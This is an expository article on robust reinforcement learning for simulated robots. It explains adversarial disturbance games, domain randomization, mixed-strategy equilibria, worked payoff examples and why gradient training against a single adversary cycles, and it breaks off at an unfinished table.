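# Mixed-strategy equilibria and adversary populations for robust control

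## The disturbance game and the idea of a mixed strategy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusting itself to collect more reward. For robots, most of this training happens in a physics simulator, because practice on real hardware is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But no simulator matches the real robot and its surroundings exactly. The robot may be heavier than its model, or it may step onto ice after training on carpet, and a controller trained only on the simulator's physics can fail.

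Robust control, a branch of control theory, designs controllers for the worst disturbance within some limit. The reinforcement-learning version trains the controller alongside an adversary, a second program that disturbs the robot during training and earns reward when the controller does badly. The basic form has one adversary, which researchers have since replaced with a probability distribution over adversaries, known in game theory as a mixed strategy. The three main ways to train against a mixed strategy are to keep a population of fixed size, to sample adversaries with noisy gradient steps, or to grow a population by repeatedly adding the policy that does best against the opponents found so far.

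### The disturbance game

A state is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment. For a pole on a moving cart, a standard test task, the list has four entries: the position and velocity of the cart and of the pole. A policy is a rule that turns the state into an action, such as a push on the cart, or into a probability distribution over actions. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

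$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one fixed simulator.

The disturbance game adds a second player, the adversary. At every step, the controller and the adversary both observe the state and act simultaneously, and the next state depends on both actions. When the controller receives reward $r_t$, the adversary receives $-r_t$. The game is therefore zero-sum, and the adversary's only goal is to lower the controller's return.

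Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced the form of the game that later papers call RARL, after the paper's title, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They call the controller the "protagonist"; other papers call it the agent. Each player in their experiments is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The weights are $\theta$ for the controller's network and $\omega$ for the adversary's. Most of the theory needs only one function, $h(\theta, \omega)$, which is the expected return of controller $\theta$ against adversary $\omega$. Training the controller raises $h$, and training the adversary lowers it.

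### Forces on the body and noise on the actions

A designer still has to decide what the adversary can do. Pinto and colleagues start from the idea in control theory that errors in a model act like extra forces on the robot. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles a force at the point of contact, opposing the motion. They argue that listing every parameter that might differ between the simulator and the world is infeasible, so they let the adversary apply forces to the robot instead.

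The designer chooses where the adversary pushes. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a plane, the adversary applies forces to the torso and both feet. On the one-legged hopper, it pushes only on the foot. The learned pushes are often easy to interpret. When a cart balancing a pole is still and the pole is already tilting, the adversary increases the tilt. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the pole falls unless the cart speeds up. Pushing the other way would be a weaker attack, because the controller could steady the pole by slowing the cart.

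The maximum force sets the adversary's strength. When it is zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and when it is very high, no controller can do the task and training becomes unstable. Pinto and colleagues note that a designer could also let the adversary change the friction or the robot's mass during an episode, because the adversary exists only in a simulator.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, put the disturbance into the controller's own commands. The controller chooses an action $a$, the adversary chooses an action $\bar{a}$ from the same range, and the robot executes a blend:

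$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value they chose for their main experiments, if the controller commands full power forward (+1) and the adversary commands full reverse (−1), the resulting action is 0.8. With $\alpha = 0$, the adversary has no effect. They call this the noisy action robust Markov decision process, or NR-MDP; "action-noise game" is a plainer name. Their paper also defines a variant in which the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability $\alpha$ instead of blending with it. They compare the replacement variant to someone suddenly shoving the robot, and the blended one to a robot that is heavier or lighter than its model, since extra weight works like a constant opposing force.

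Later experiments differ in small ways that affect how their results should be read. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) adds the adversary's action to the controller's instead of blending the two. It limits the controller's action to between −1 and 1 and, separately, the adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25. If only the sum were limited, the controller could cancel the adversary by holding its own action at the edge of the range. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the blend but writes $\delta$ for $\alpha$. It also describes both kinds of adversary as players in the same two-player game under different restrictions. The force adversary has a limited set of actions, while the action-noise adversary can take any action the controller can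 but has a limited share in the combined action.

Action noise is the easier of the two to set up, because it needs only one number, $\alpha$, and no knowledge of the robot's weak points. But it can disturb the robot only through its motors. If no motor can move the robot sideways, for example, action noise can't imitate a sideways gust. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that such an adversary may be unable to produce some of the changes a designer cares about, such as changes in mass or friction.

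Pinto and colleagues hypothesize that a force can stand in for an incorrect mass or friction coefficient. They tested this by changing both quantities after training. On the hopper and the half-cheetah, controllers trained against an adversary received more reward than ordinary ones for most combinations of mass and friction. These results support the hypothesis for two properties of simple simulated bodies. They don't show how well forces stand in for other kinds of error, and none of the tests used a physical robot.

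The adversary can also act through other channels. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) lists work in which the adversary corrupts the controller's observations, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still names actions, observations and environment dynamics as the usual targets. The 2022 paper also objects that all these methods assume the designer has set the adversary's limits sensibly. If the limits are too loose, the controller trains against disturbances far harsher than any the robot will meet.

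### Domain randomization

The main alternative has no adversary. In domain randomization the designer writes down a distribution over the simulator's physical parameters, and the training program draws a fresh set at the start of each episode. With $\xi$ for the parameters and $P$ for the designer's distribution, the controller maximises its average return:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[\,\text{return of controller } \theta \text{ under physics } \xi\,\right]$$

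*Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) states the objective in this form and gives masses, friction coefficients and the elastic properties of soft materials as examples of $\xi$. The ranges can be wide. *TRANSIC* (2024), a paper on moving policies from simulation to real robots, multiplies the robot's mass by a factor drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 and its friction by one from 0.7 to 1.3. Researchers hope that the real values fall within these ranges. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) cites several cases in which a controller moved from such a simulator to a physical machine without further training.

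The result depends on $P$, which a person chooses. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) observe in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* that earlier work tuned it by hand, and they find that the choice has a large effect on real-world performance. Vinitsky and colleagues also found that the choice mattered on the half-cheetah. When they scaled friction by factors between 0.1 and 0.9, the controller did well on slippery ground but poorly elsewhere, and over that same range it earned less reward than a controller trained without randomization. When they moved the range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization gave the most robust controller they compared.

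In the slippery experiment, the controller did badly on very nearly the average that it had trained to maximise, so the training procedure must have failed to find a good solution. A high average can hide a bad worst case, but that does not explain this result. Vinitsky and colleagues also attribute the failure partly to the optimisation.

In a disturbance game, the designer specifies what the adversary may do but does not have to choose how likely each disturbance is. The adversary's training determines which disturbances the controller encounters and how often.

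### The wind game

A very small game is enough to show why one adversary may not do. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies a wind from the north or from the south. Suppose that the robot has three postures. It can lean north, lean south, or brace, which means walking slowly with its feet wide apart. The wind keeps its direction for the whole episode. Leaning into it earns a return of 10, leaning the wrong way earns 0 because the robot falls, and bracing earns 6 in either wind. (The bracing posture and the payoffs are additions to the original story.)

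| Controller's posture | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Brace | 6 | 6 |

The controller picks a row to maximize the return, and the adversary picks a column to minimize it. Each commits before the episode starts, without seeing the other's choice. A robot with memory could infer the direction from the first few steps and change its posture. The table rules that out, and the controllers in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments could not do it either, because they had no memory.

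### Pure and mixed strategies

A pure strategy is one fixed policy, which is a row or column of the table or, in a real task, a single setting of $\theta$ or $\omega$. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over policies. The player draws one policy from it at the start of each episode and keeps that policy to the end. For example, an adversary plays a mixed strategy if it tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether the wind will blow from the north or the south throughout.

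The timing of the random draw matters. Most policies in continuous control are already random. At each step, the network outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve and draws a new action from it. Redrawing at every step does not give the robot a steady wind from an unknown side. If the spread is small, Vinitsky and colleagues argue, the controller can simply counteract the predictable push. If the spread is large, the pushes cancel over time and the controller learns that wind averages out. Over 100 steps, a wind of strength 1 that keeps its direction delivers a total push of 100, while a wind whose direction is redrawn at each step typically delivers a net push of about 10. A controller that copes with the changing wind could therefore still let the robot fall in the steady one.

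Most work on robust reinforcement learning has tried to solve the game in pure strategies:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\omega}\ h(\theta, \omega)$$

The more general problem replaces $\theta$ with a distribution $p$ over controllers and $\omega$ with a distribution $q$ over adversaries:

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim q}\left[\,h(\theta, \omega)\,\right]$$

The pure problem is a special case of the mixed one, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single policy. Domain randomization is another special case. If $\omega$ stands for the physical parameters and $q$ is fixed at the designer's choice, the mixed problem reduces to the averaging objective above.

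An adversary gains nothing by mixing against a controller whose strategy is fixed. For a known $p$, the expected return under a mixture of adversaries is a weighted average of the returns under each of them. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so one well-chosen adversary does at least as much damage as any mixture. Mixing helps the adversary only because the controller adapts. If the wind always blows from the north, for example, the robot learns to lean north and gets a return of 10.

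### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

The policy that does best against a given opponent, or a given mixture of opponents, is a best response. Leaning north is the controller's best response to a constant north wind. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by changing alone. In pure strategies, a pair $(\theta^*, \omega^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for every other $\theta$ and $\omega$,

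$$h(\theta, \omega^*) \ \le\ h(\theta^*, \omega^*) \ \le\ h(\theta^*, \omega)$$

The left-hand inequality means that no other controller does better against $\omega^*$, and the right-hand one means that no other adversary does more harm to $\theta^*$. The mixed version replaces the policies with distributions over them and $h$ with its expected value. An equilibrium is mixed if at least one side's strategy is mixed. Some disturbance games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Tessler and colleagues prove this for deterministic policies with a one-state example of the action-noise game.

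The expected return at equilibrium is the value of the game, $v^*$. This value matters in robust control because a controller that plays its equilibrium strategy gets an average return of at least $v^*$ against every adversary the rules allow. The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside those rules.

Exploitability measures how far a controller falls short of that guarantee. For a controller strategy $p$ it is

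$$v^* - \min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[\,h(\theta, \omega)\,\right]$$

that is, the value of the game minus the return against the most damaging adversary. An equilibrium strategy scores zero. A robot that always leans north can earn as little as 0, so its exploitability is the entire value of the wind game.

Papers define exploitability differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calculates this shortfall for each player and uses the term for the average over both, as does the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it for each player separately. The one-player version suits robust control better because only the controller is deployed.

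Measuring exploitability takes more training. Timbers and colleagues note that once the controller's policy is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and standard methods can search for the best response. The search may miss the most damaging adversary, in which case the measured exploitability is too low. The value $v^*$ is also usually unknown for a robot task, but comparing two controllers in the same game doesn't require it. Because $v^*$ is the same for both, the difference between their worst-case returns is also the difference in their exploitability.

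## When one adversary is enough and when a distribution is needed

A single adversary can be enough if the disturbance game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The wind game has no such equilibrium and is small enough to solve by hand.

### Solving the wind game

Suppose each side must pick one strategy and keep it. If the robot commits first, leaning north or south may return 0, while bracing returns 6 in either wind, so 6 is the best return that a single posture can guarantee. If the adversary commits first, the robot can lean into whichever wind was chosen and get 10, so no single wind can hold it below 10.

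$$\max_{\text{posture}}\ \min_{\text{wind}}\ \text{return} = 6 \qquad\qquad \min_{\text{wind}}\ \max_{\text{posture}}\ \text{return} = 10$$

If the game had a pure equilibrium, the two numbers would be equal, because the controller could guarantee the value of the game and the adversary could hold it to that value. They differ by 4, so there is no pure equilibrium. Checking each cell of the table confirms this. Wherever the robot leans into the wind, the adversary gains by reversing the wind, and in every other cell the robot gains by leaning into it.

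Now let the adversary blow from the north with probability $q$, decided once per episode. Leaning north earns $10q$ on average, leaning south earns $10(1-q)$, and bracing earns 6. If $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, neither way of leaning earns more than 6, so bracing is a best response. The robot can guarantee 6 by bracing, and the adversary can keep it from averaging more, so the value of the game is 6. In equilibrium the robot always braces and the adversary uses any $q$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

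Only the adversary mixes in this equilibrium. The controller plays a single posture, which an engineer could deploy as one policy. The distribution over winds matters during training because it makes bracing the most rewarding posture, whereas under a constant wind the robot learns to lean. The weights also matter, because at $q = 0.7$ leaning north earns 7 on average, and a controller trained on that mixture would lean north and fall whenever the wind came from the south.

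The controller doesn't need to mix because bracing is a good compromise. If bracing earned 4 instead of 6, the robot would do better by tossing a coin to choose between the two leaning postures, which guarantees an average of 5. Both sides would then have to randomise, and the engineer would have to decide whether to deploy a randomised controller.

One can also find the bracing posture without a distribution by training an adversary from scratch for each candidate controller and scoring the controller by its return against that adversary. This solves the pure max-min problem directly, and bracing gets the highest score, 6. But every candidate requires a full adversary training run. Most methods instead update the two players side by side, so the controller learns from whatever adversary it currently faces.

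### Equilibria in finite and continuous games

The wind game is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. If each player has a finite number of pure strategies, then

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim q}\left[h(\theta,\omega)\right] \;=\; \min_{q}\ \max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim q}\left[h(\theta,\omega)\right]$$

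where $p$ and $q$ range over all probability distributions on the two sets of strategies. In any game, the left side cannot exceed the right side. The theorem adds that mixing closes the gap completely, so every finite zero-sum game has a value and at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed.

A neural network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so the finite theorem does not cover it. In 1952, Irving Glicksberg extended the result to continuous games, showing that a mixed equilibrium exists if each player's set of strategies is nonempty and compact and the payoffs are continuous (summarised in Martin and Sandholm, 2022, *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*). A set of possible weight settings is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, which a designer can ensure by capping the size of the weights.

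Continuity means that a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the expected return. A fall can end an episode, so the return of a single run may jump when a policy changes slightly. The average over many runs still changes smoothly if both policies add random noise to their actions, the spread of the noise never shrinks to zero, rewards are bounded, and episodes have limited length. Deterministic policies don't have this smoothing. The continuity condition can't simply be dropped, because some games with discontinuous payoffs have no value even in mixed strategies. Martin and Sandholm mention later theorems that allow some kinds of discontinuity.

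Glicksberg's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but that equilibrium may need infinitely many policies. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a population of three or five adversaries is large enough. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) includes games of this kind in its tests. Its method represents a strategy as a weighted mixture of a fixed number of bell curves, which cannot match an arbitrary distribution. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which adds another policy every round, therefore came closer to the equilibrium in one of the games.

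### When pure strategies are enough

A player has no need to mix if it can do at least as well by playing the average of its policies. For the controller, this is the condition that $h$ is concave in $\theta$. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of the controllers in a mixture $p$, concavity gives

$$h(\bar\theta, \omega) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[h(\theta,\omega)\right] \quad \text{for every adversary } \omega$$

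and $\bar\theta$ can replace the whole mixture. In the same way, if $h$ is convex in $\omega$, the average adversary does at least as much damage as a mixture of adversaries. When both conditions hold, $h$ is continuous and the two sets of strategies are convex and compact, a pure equilibrium exists. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, attribute this result to Maurice Sion's theorem of 1958.

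A one-step example shows what each condition does. Suppose a robot tries to stay on a line. It pushes sideways with force $u$, a gust pushes with force $w$ between −1 and 1, and the return is

$$-(u+w)^2 - u^2$$

The first term penalises leaving the line and the second penalises effort. This return is concave in $u$ but not convex in $w$. If the gust is always $w = 1$, the robot's best push is $u = -0.5$, which gives a return of −0.5. If the gust is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the expected return is $-2u^2 - 1$, so the best push is zero and the expected return is −1. The controller can play a pure strategy, but the adversary must mix, as in the wind game.

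Adding $2w^2$ to the robot's return penalizes the adversary for its effort. The total becomes $-2u^2 - 2uw + w^2$, which is convex in $w$. With both forces at zero, neither side can gain by changing alone, so the game has a pure equilibrium with value 0. The force and action-noise games in the robot experiments cap the adversary's strength but do not penalize its use. Without a penalty, the adversary has reason to push as hard as it can in one direction or the other.

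A designer can rarely check these conditions for a neural network. Gidel and colleagues note that the payoff is generally not concave or convex in the weights, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues offer a more practical guide, which is the number of ways the controller can fail. If there is only one, they expect all the adversaries in a population to come to resemble the worst one. A population can improve on a single adversary only when there are several ways to fail, such as falling north and falling south.

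Pure strategies also suffice for the controller in a robust Markov decision process with rectangular uncertainty, where the adversary chooses the dynamics separately for every state and action and no choice restricts another. Tessler and colleagues prove a stronger result for the replacement version of the action-noise game, where the two actions are never blended. This game has an equilibrium in which both policies are deterministic. If the controller picks $a$ and the adversary picks $b$ in state $s$, the expected reward at that step is

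$$(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a) + \alpha\,r(s,b)$$

The next-state probabilities split the same way. Neither term contains both actions, so the best choice of $a$ at this step does not depend on $b$, and neither player gains by being unpredictable.

The split also makes the adversary easier to train. To improve it against a fixed estimate of future returns, the algorithm only has to minimise over the adversary's action. Tessler and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, alternating between the two players in this way converges to the value of the game. In the blended version, the same step requires solving a small game between the players at every state. A similar convergence result holds if the algorithm solves those games exactly, but the paper's analysis does not cover minimising over the adversary's action alone. The paper's neural-network experiments use this simpler update for both versions,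 and Tessler and colleagues call it a heuristic for the blended one. Both Vinitsky and colleagues and Kamalaruban and colleagues later built on the blended or added action, which has fewer guarantees.

Tessler and colleagues also tested a prediction of this theory. If a deterministic equilibrium exists, the order of maximising and minimising should not matter, so in the replacement game, performance should not depend on whether the controller or the adversary gets more updates. They expected performance in the blended game to suffer. In the experiment, giving the adversary more updates than the controller made performance worse, contrary to the prediction for the replacement game. They suggest that the controller may have received too few updates, since the total number of training steps was fixed, or that a better-trained adversary pushed it towards a poor solution faster. Even when a pure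 equilibrium exists, training may not find it.

### A game in which the controller must randomise

For the blended action-noise game, Tessler and colleagues give a counterexample with a single state. The reward is the square of the executed action:

$$r = \big((1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,b\big)^2, \qquad a, b \in [-1, 1]$$

The controller tries to keep the executed action far from zero in either direction, and the adversary tries to keep it near zero. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$. If the controller always plays $a = 1$, the adversary responds with $b = -1$, so the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. No other fixed action does better. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is $b = 0$, because any other choice helps a controller that pushes in the same direction. The controller then gets $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

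With deterministic policies, then, the controller can guarantee only 0.64 while the adversary can hold it only to 0.81. There is no equilibrium between them. But suppose that the controller plays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its expected reward is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2 b^2$$

since the cross terms cancel. (The published proof prints $b$ in place of $b^2$, which does not affect the conclusion.) The adversary can do no better than $b = 0$, and the controller gets 0.81. Averaging the two actions would be no substitute, because their average is 0 and earns at most 0.01. For $\alpha$ above 0.5 the advantage of mixing is even clearer. The adversary can cancel any fixed action completely, leaving a deterministic controller with a guarantee of zero.

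The roles are the reverse of those in the wind game, because here the controller must randomise and one deterministic adversary is optimal. Vinitsky and colleagues use the counterexample to prove that looking for an equilibrium in deterministic policies can fail, but it does not establish a need for several adversaries. It does not require a population of controllers either, since one policy can randomise each time it acts.

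A standard network may not be able to represent that coin toss. Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic networks, and they acknowledge that this restricts the search in the blended game. Most other work uses a bell curve for each action, but Kubíček and colleagues point out that one bell curve can never approximate an even mix of −1 and 1. It has a single peak, so a curve centred between the two values has its highest density where the player least wants to be.

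Limits on the action weaken this objection. If the software clips every out-of-range draw to the nearest limit, draws from a very wide bell curve land mostly on the two limits. In the counterexample with $\alpha = 0.1$, a controller with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, clipped to $[-1,1]$, guarantees about 0.77, which is better than the 0.64 of the best deterministic controller. A standard deviation of 1 guarantees only about 0.42, so a controller that starts with a moderate spread and gradually widens it has to pass through worse policies.

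### Randomness per episode and randomness per step

A coin toss at every step is enough in a game with one state, but it makes the wind change during an episode, while a single toss at the start keeps the wind steady. Suppose, for example, that the robot has a fourth posture, walking upright, which earns 9 when the wind changes at random at every step but only 1 in a steady wind. In the changing wind, bracing still earns 6 and leaning earns 5.

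| Controller's posture | Steady north wind | Steady south wind | One coin toss per episode | A coin toss at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Brace | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Walk upright | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The winds in the last two columns have the same probability of coming from the north at any given step, and differ only in whether the wind at one step predicts the wind at the next. Against the wind that changes at every step, the best response is to walk upright, which returns 9. The same controller gets 1 in a steady wind. The value of the game is still 6, because bracing guarantees 6 and an adversary that chooses the wind's direction with one coin toss per episode limits any controller to an average of 6. The upright controller therefore has an exploitability of 5.

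The adversary would therefore prefer a steady wind from an unpredictable side. Suppose that it has no memory and nothing in its input reveals what it did before. At each step it blows from the north with the same probability $p$. Over two steps, the probability that the direction stays the same is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 1 only if $p$ is 0 or 1. In either case the direction is certain from the start, and the controller can lean into it. No value of $p$ makes the wind both steady and unpredictable.

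The game-theoretic result behind this is Kuhn's theorem, which Harold Kuhn published in 1953. A player using a behaviour strategy makes a fresh random choice at each move, based on what it knows at that point. A player has perfect recall if it remembers its own past moves and everything it has observed. Kuhn proved that for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same outcome probabilities, and vice versa.

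An adversary with perfect recall can reproduce the steady wind with per-step randomness. It tosses a coin to choose a direction on the first step, then repeats that direction on every later step. A memoryless adversary can't do this because it doesn't remember its previous direction. Kuhn's theorem requires perfect recall, so it doesn't apply here, and drawing one policy per episode can produce behavior that drawing one action per step cannot.

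This makes precise the argument by Vinitsky and colleagues that a single Gaussian adversary cannot represent a persistent wind of unknown direction. The main problem is that the adversary cannot make successive pushes agree unless its input carries some information about the earlier ones. The shape of the bell curve matters less. A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, clipped to the paper's limits of ±0.25, would put about 80% of its draws on one limit or the other, so the adversary would still push strongly in both directions.

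In a robot task, the adversary's input often does carry a trace of its earlier actions. The adversary in their experiments sees the same input as the controller, which includes the current observation of the robot and the controller's previous action, but not the adversary's own previous action. But if the wind has tilted the robot to the south, the tilt shows where the wind came from. An adversary could push in a random direction while the robot is upright and then push whichever way the robot is falling, which would produce a fairly steady wind from a random side without any memory.

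A theorem in the appendix to Tessler and colleagues' paper covers games with a finite number of states in which both players see the full state and may use any probability distribution over actions in each state. If the rewards and transitions are continuous in the actions, the game has a value, and both players can achieve it with policies that depend only on the current state and draw a new action at every step. The controller's equilibrium policy also protects it from a steady wind, because the adversary is allowed to blow from one side throughout.

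Under those conditions, the disturbance game needs no population of adversaries. The example in the table above doesn't meet them because the robot must keep one posture for the whole episode. Real experiments don't meet them when the networks can produce only Gaussian distributions, or when the state omits something that persists, such as a wind that the robot has so far cancelled without tilting. The argument for drawing an adversary for each episode therefore depends on the limits of the policies and their inputs, not on the zero-sum game alone.

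Memory would also change what the controller can do. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and rewards accumulate evenly. A robot with memory could brace for five steps while it works out the direction of a steady wind, then lean into the wind for the remaining 95. Its return would be about $0.05 \times 6 + 0.95 \times 10 = 9.8$. An adversary would do better against this robot by switching direction partway through. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest, as future work, training controllers to identify their opponent in this way.

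### Could one adversary with memory or a random seed replace a population?

A designer could try to supply the missing information, for example by giving the adversary memory. The designer could use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, or add the adversary's previous action to its input. The adversary can then learn to toss a coin once and repeat the result.

Another option is a random seed. The training program draws a number $z$ at the start of each episode and gives it to the adversary at every step, alongside the state. The network could learn to blow from the north when $z$ is positive and from the south when it is negative. Each value of $z$ selects one fixed policy, so a single network represents a mixed strategy exactly as defined. The program has to hold $z$ constant for the whole episode, because drawing a new value at every step would again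 let the wind change at every step.

Vinitsky and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether their population would lose its benefit if a single adversary received a random input that let it represent a mixed equilibrium. Theory gives some reason to think that it might. Gidel and colleagues study games in which the payoff is linear in the functions or distributions that the networks represent, even though it is not concave or convex in the weights. They prove that a relatively small mixture of networks can approximate an equilibrium between players of limited capacity, and that a single larger network can replace such a mixture. Intuitively, the larger network can contain the smaller ones and use its random input to select among them. One of their examples is AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. Its policy receives an extra input, sampled from the play of human experts, that describes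 how to open the game.

The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training against a robot controller would find it. If the controller currently leans north, a south wind does the most damage for every value of $z$, so training could lead the adversary to ignore the seed and produce the same wind every time. The members of a population could also converge on the same wind, but each has separate weights and a different random starting point. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on those differences, along with noise in the gradient estimates, to keep their adversaries different. One practical advantage of the single network is that it would learn from every episode, whereas each member of a population learns only from the episodes in which it plays.

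Outside robust control, Martin and Sandholm trained networks that take random noise along with an observation. They found good approximate equilibria in auctions, a visibility game and versions of Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. The number of random inputs was crucial to performance. In a game where each player acts once, noise drawn per step is the same as noise drawn per episode, so these results show that one network can learn a mixed strategy but don't test whether it can sustain a disturbance over many steps.

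Kubíček and colleagues tested games with several moves, including poker with continuous bet sizes. At each decision, their single network outputs several bell curves and the probability of choosing each one. In these games it matched or outperformed the final strategies of PSRO while using 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples of play. This is the most direct evidence here that one network can compete with a growing population. But the network chooses among its bell curves anew at each decision. As an adversary for a robot, it would still need memory, or a state that reveals its earlier pushes, to produce a steady wind from an unpredictable side.

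Neither study trains a robot controller against its adversary, so answering the question that Vinitsky and colleagues raised would require a more specific comparison. A researcher could train one controller against a population, a second against a single adversary with a seed held fixed for each episode, and a third against an adversary whose seed changes at every step. All three would need the same number of simulated steps and the same limits on the disturbance. If the first two controllers proved equally hard to exploit and the third did worse, that would suggest that keeping the seed fixed within an episode matters more than the number of networks. If only the population helped, the reason would more likely be how training proceeds. Kamalaruban and colleagues already defend mixed strategies by claiming that sampling makes training more stable, and they explicitly leave aside whether a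 mixed equilibrium is a better goal than a pure one.

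## Why training against one adversary cycles

A controller trained against a single adversary can be fragile in two ways. It may overfit, learning to beat that adversary but doing badly against others. Or the two may cycle, each countering the other's last change, so the controller keeps changing without becoming harder to exploit.

A robot that trains in a constant north wind overfits and would fall in a south wind, but its training does not cycle because the adversary never changes. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, observed overfitting in small grid-world video games, where policies that had learned side by side did not generalise well to other partners and opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues later measured such overfitting in simulated robots. The obvious remedy is to let the adversary keep learning, which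 makes cycling possible.

### Alternating best responses

Suppose the wind starts in the north and the two sides take turns, each learning the best response to the other's current policy. The robot leans north and earns 10. The adversary switches to a south wind, and the return drops to 0. The robot then leans south and earns 10, the adversary switches back to the north, and the return drops to 0 again. The return alternates between 10 and 0 for as long as training lasts, and it does the same if both sides update at once.

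The robot never learns to brace, because bracing is never the best response to a single wind. Bracing earns 6, while leaning into the wind earns 10. A better learning algorithm would not help, because both players already find an exact best response every time. The problem is that the robot trains on only one wind direction at a time. An engineer can also mistake the training curve for progress, because the controller's return climbs back to 10 after each of its updates.

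### Small gradient steps

Robust reinforcement learning usually changes the weights in small steps, so one might hope that the two sides would meet somewhere in the middle. The simplest test is a game in which each player controls one number:

$$h(\theta, \omega) = \theta\,\omega$$

Here $\theta$ could be how far the robot leans north and $\omega$ how hard the wind blows from the north, with negative values meaning south. The return is positive when the robot leans into the wind. Unlike the wind game, this game has a pure equilibrium, where both numbers are zero. If training fails to reach it, the reason can't be that no pure equilibrium exists.

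Gradient ascent for the controller and descent for the adversary, with step size $\eta$ and both players moving at once, gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t - \eta\,\theta_t$$

Squaring both equations and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$\theta_{t+1}^2 + \omega_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(\theta_t^2 + \omega_t^2)$$

Every step therefore increases the squared distance from the equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.1$ it grows by 1% per step, or by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps. The players also circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, so they spiral outward. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that the players would follow a circle if their steps were infinitely small, but a finite step goes along the tangent and lands outside the circle. A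 smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) states that simultaneous steps diverge at every positive constant step size in games of this form.

If the players take turns, the adversary responds to the controller's new value, and $\theta_{t+1}$ replaces $\theta_t$ in the second equation. Bailey and colleagues show that these alternating steps preserve a quantity that, for this game, is proportional to

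$$\theta^2 + \omega^2 + \eta\,\theta\,\omega$$

For step sizes below 2, this keeps the players on a closed curve around the equilibrium, so they no longer spiral outward but still don't converge to it. The curve is nearly a circle when $\eta$ is small.

The extra-gradient method computes where a simultaneous step would take both players, evaluates the gradients at that point, and applies them from the original position. Each player thus responds to where its opponent is about to be. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) show in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that each step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, which is less than 1 for any $\eta$ below 1. The method needs two gradient computations per step, but they also describe a variant that reuses the gradient from the previous step.

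| Update rule ($\eta = 0.1$, starting from $\theta = 1$, $\omega = 0$) | Squared distance at each step | Squared distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
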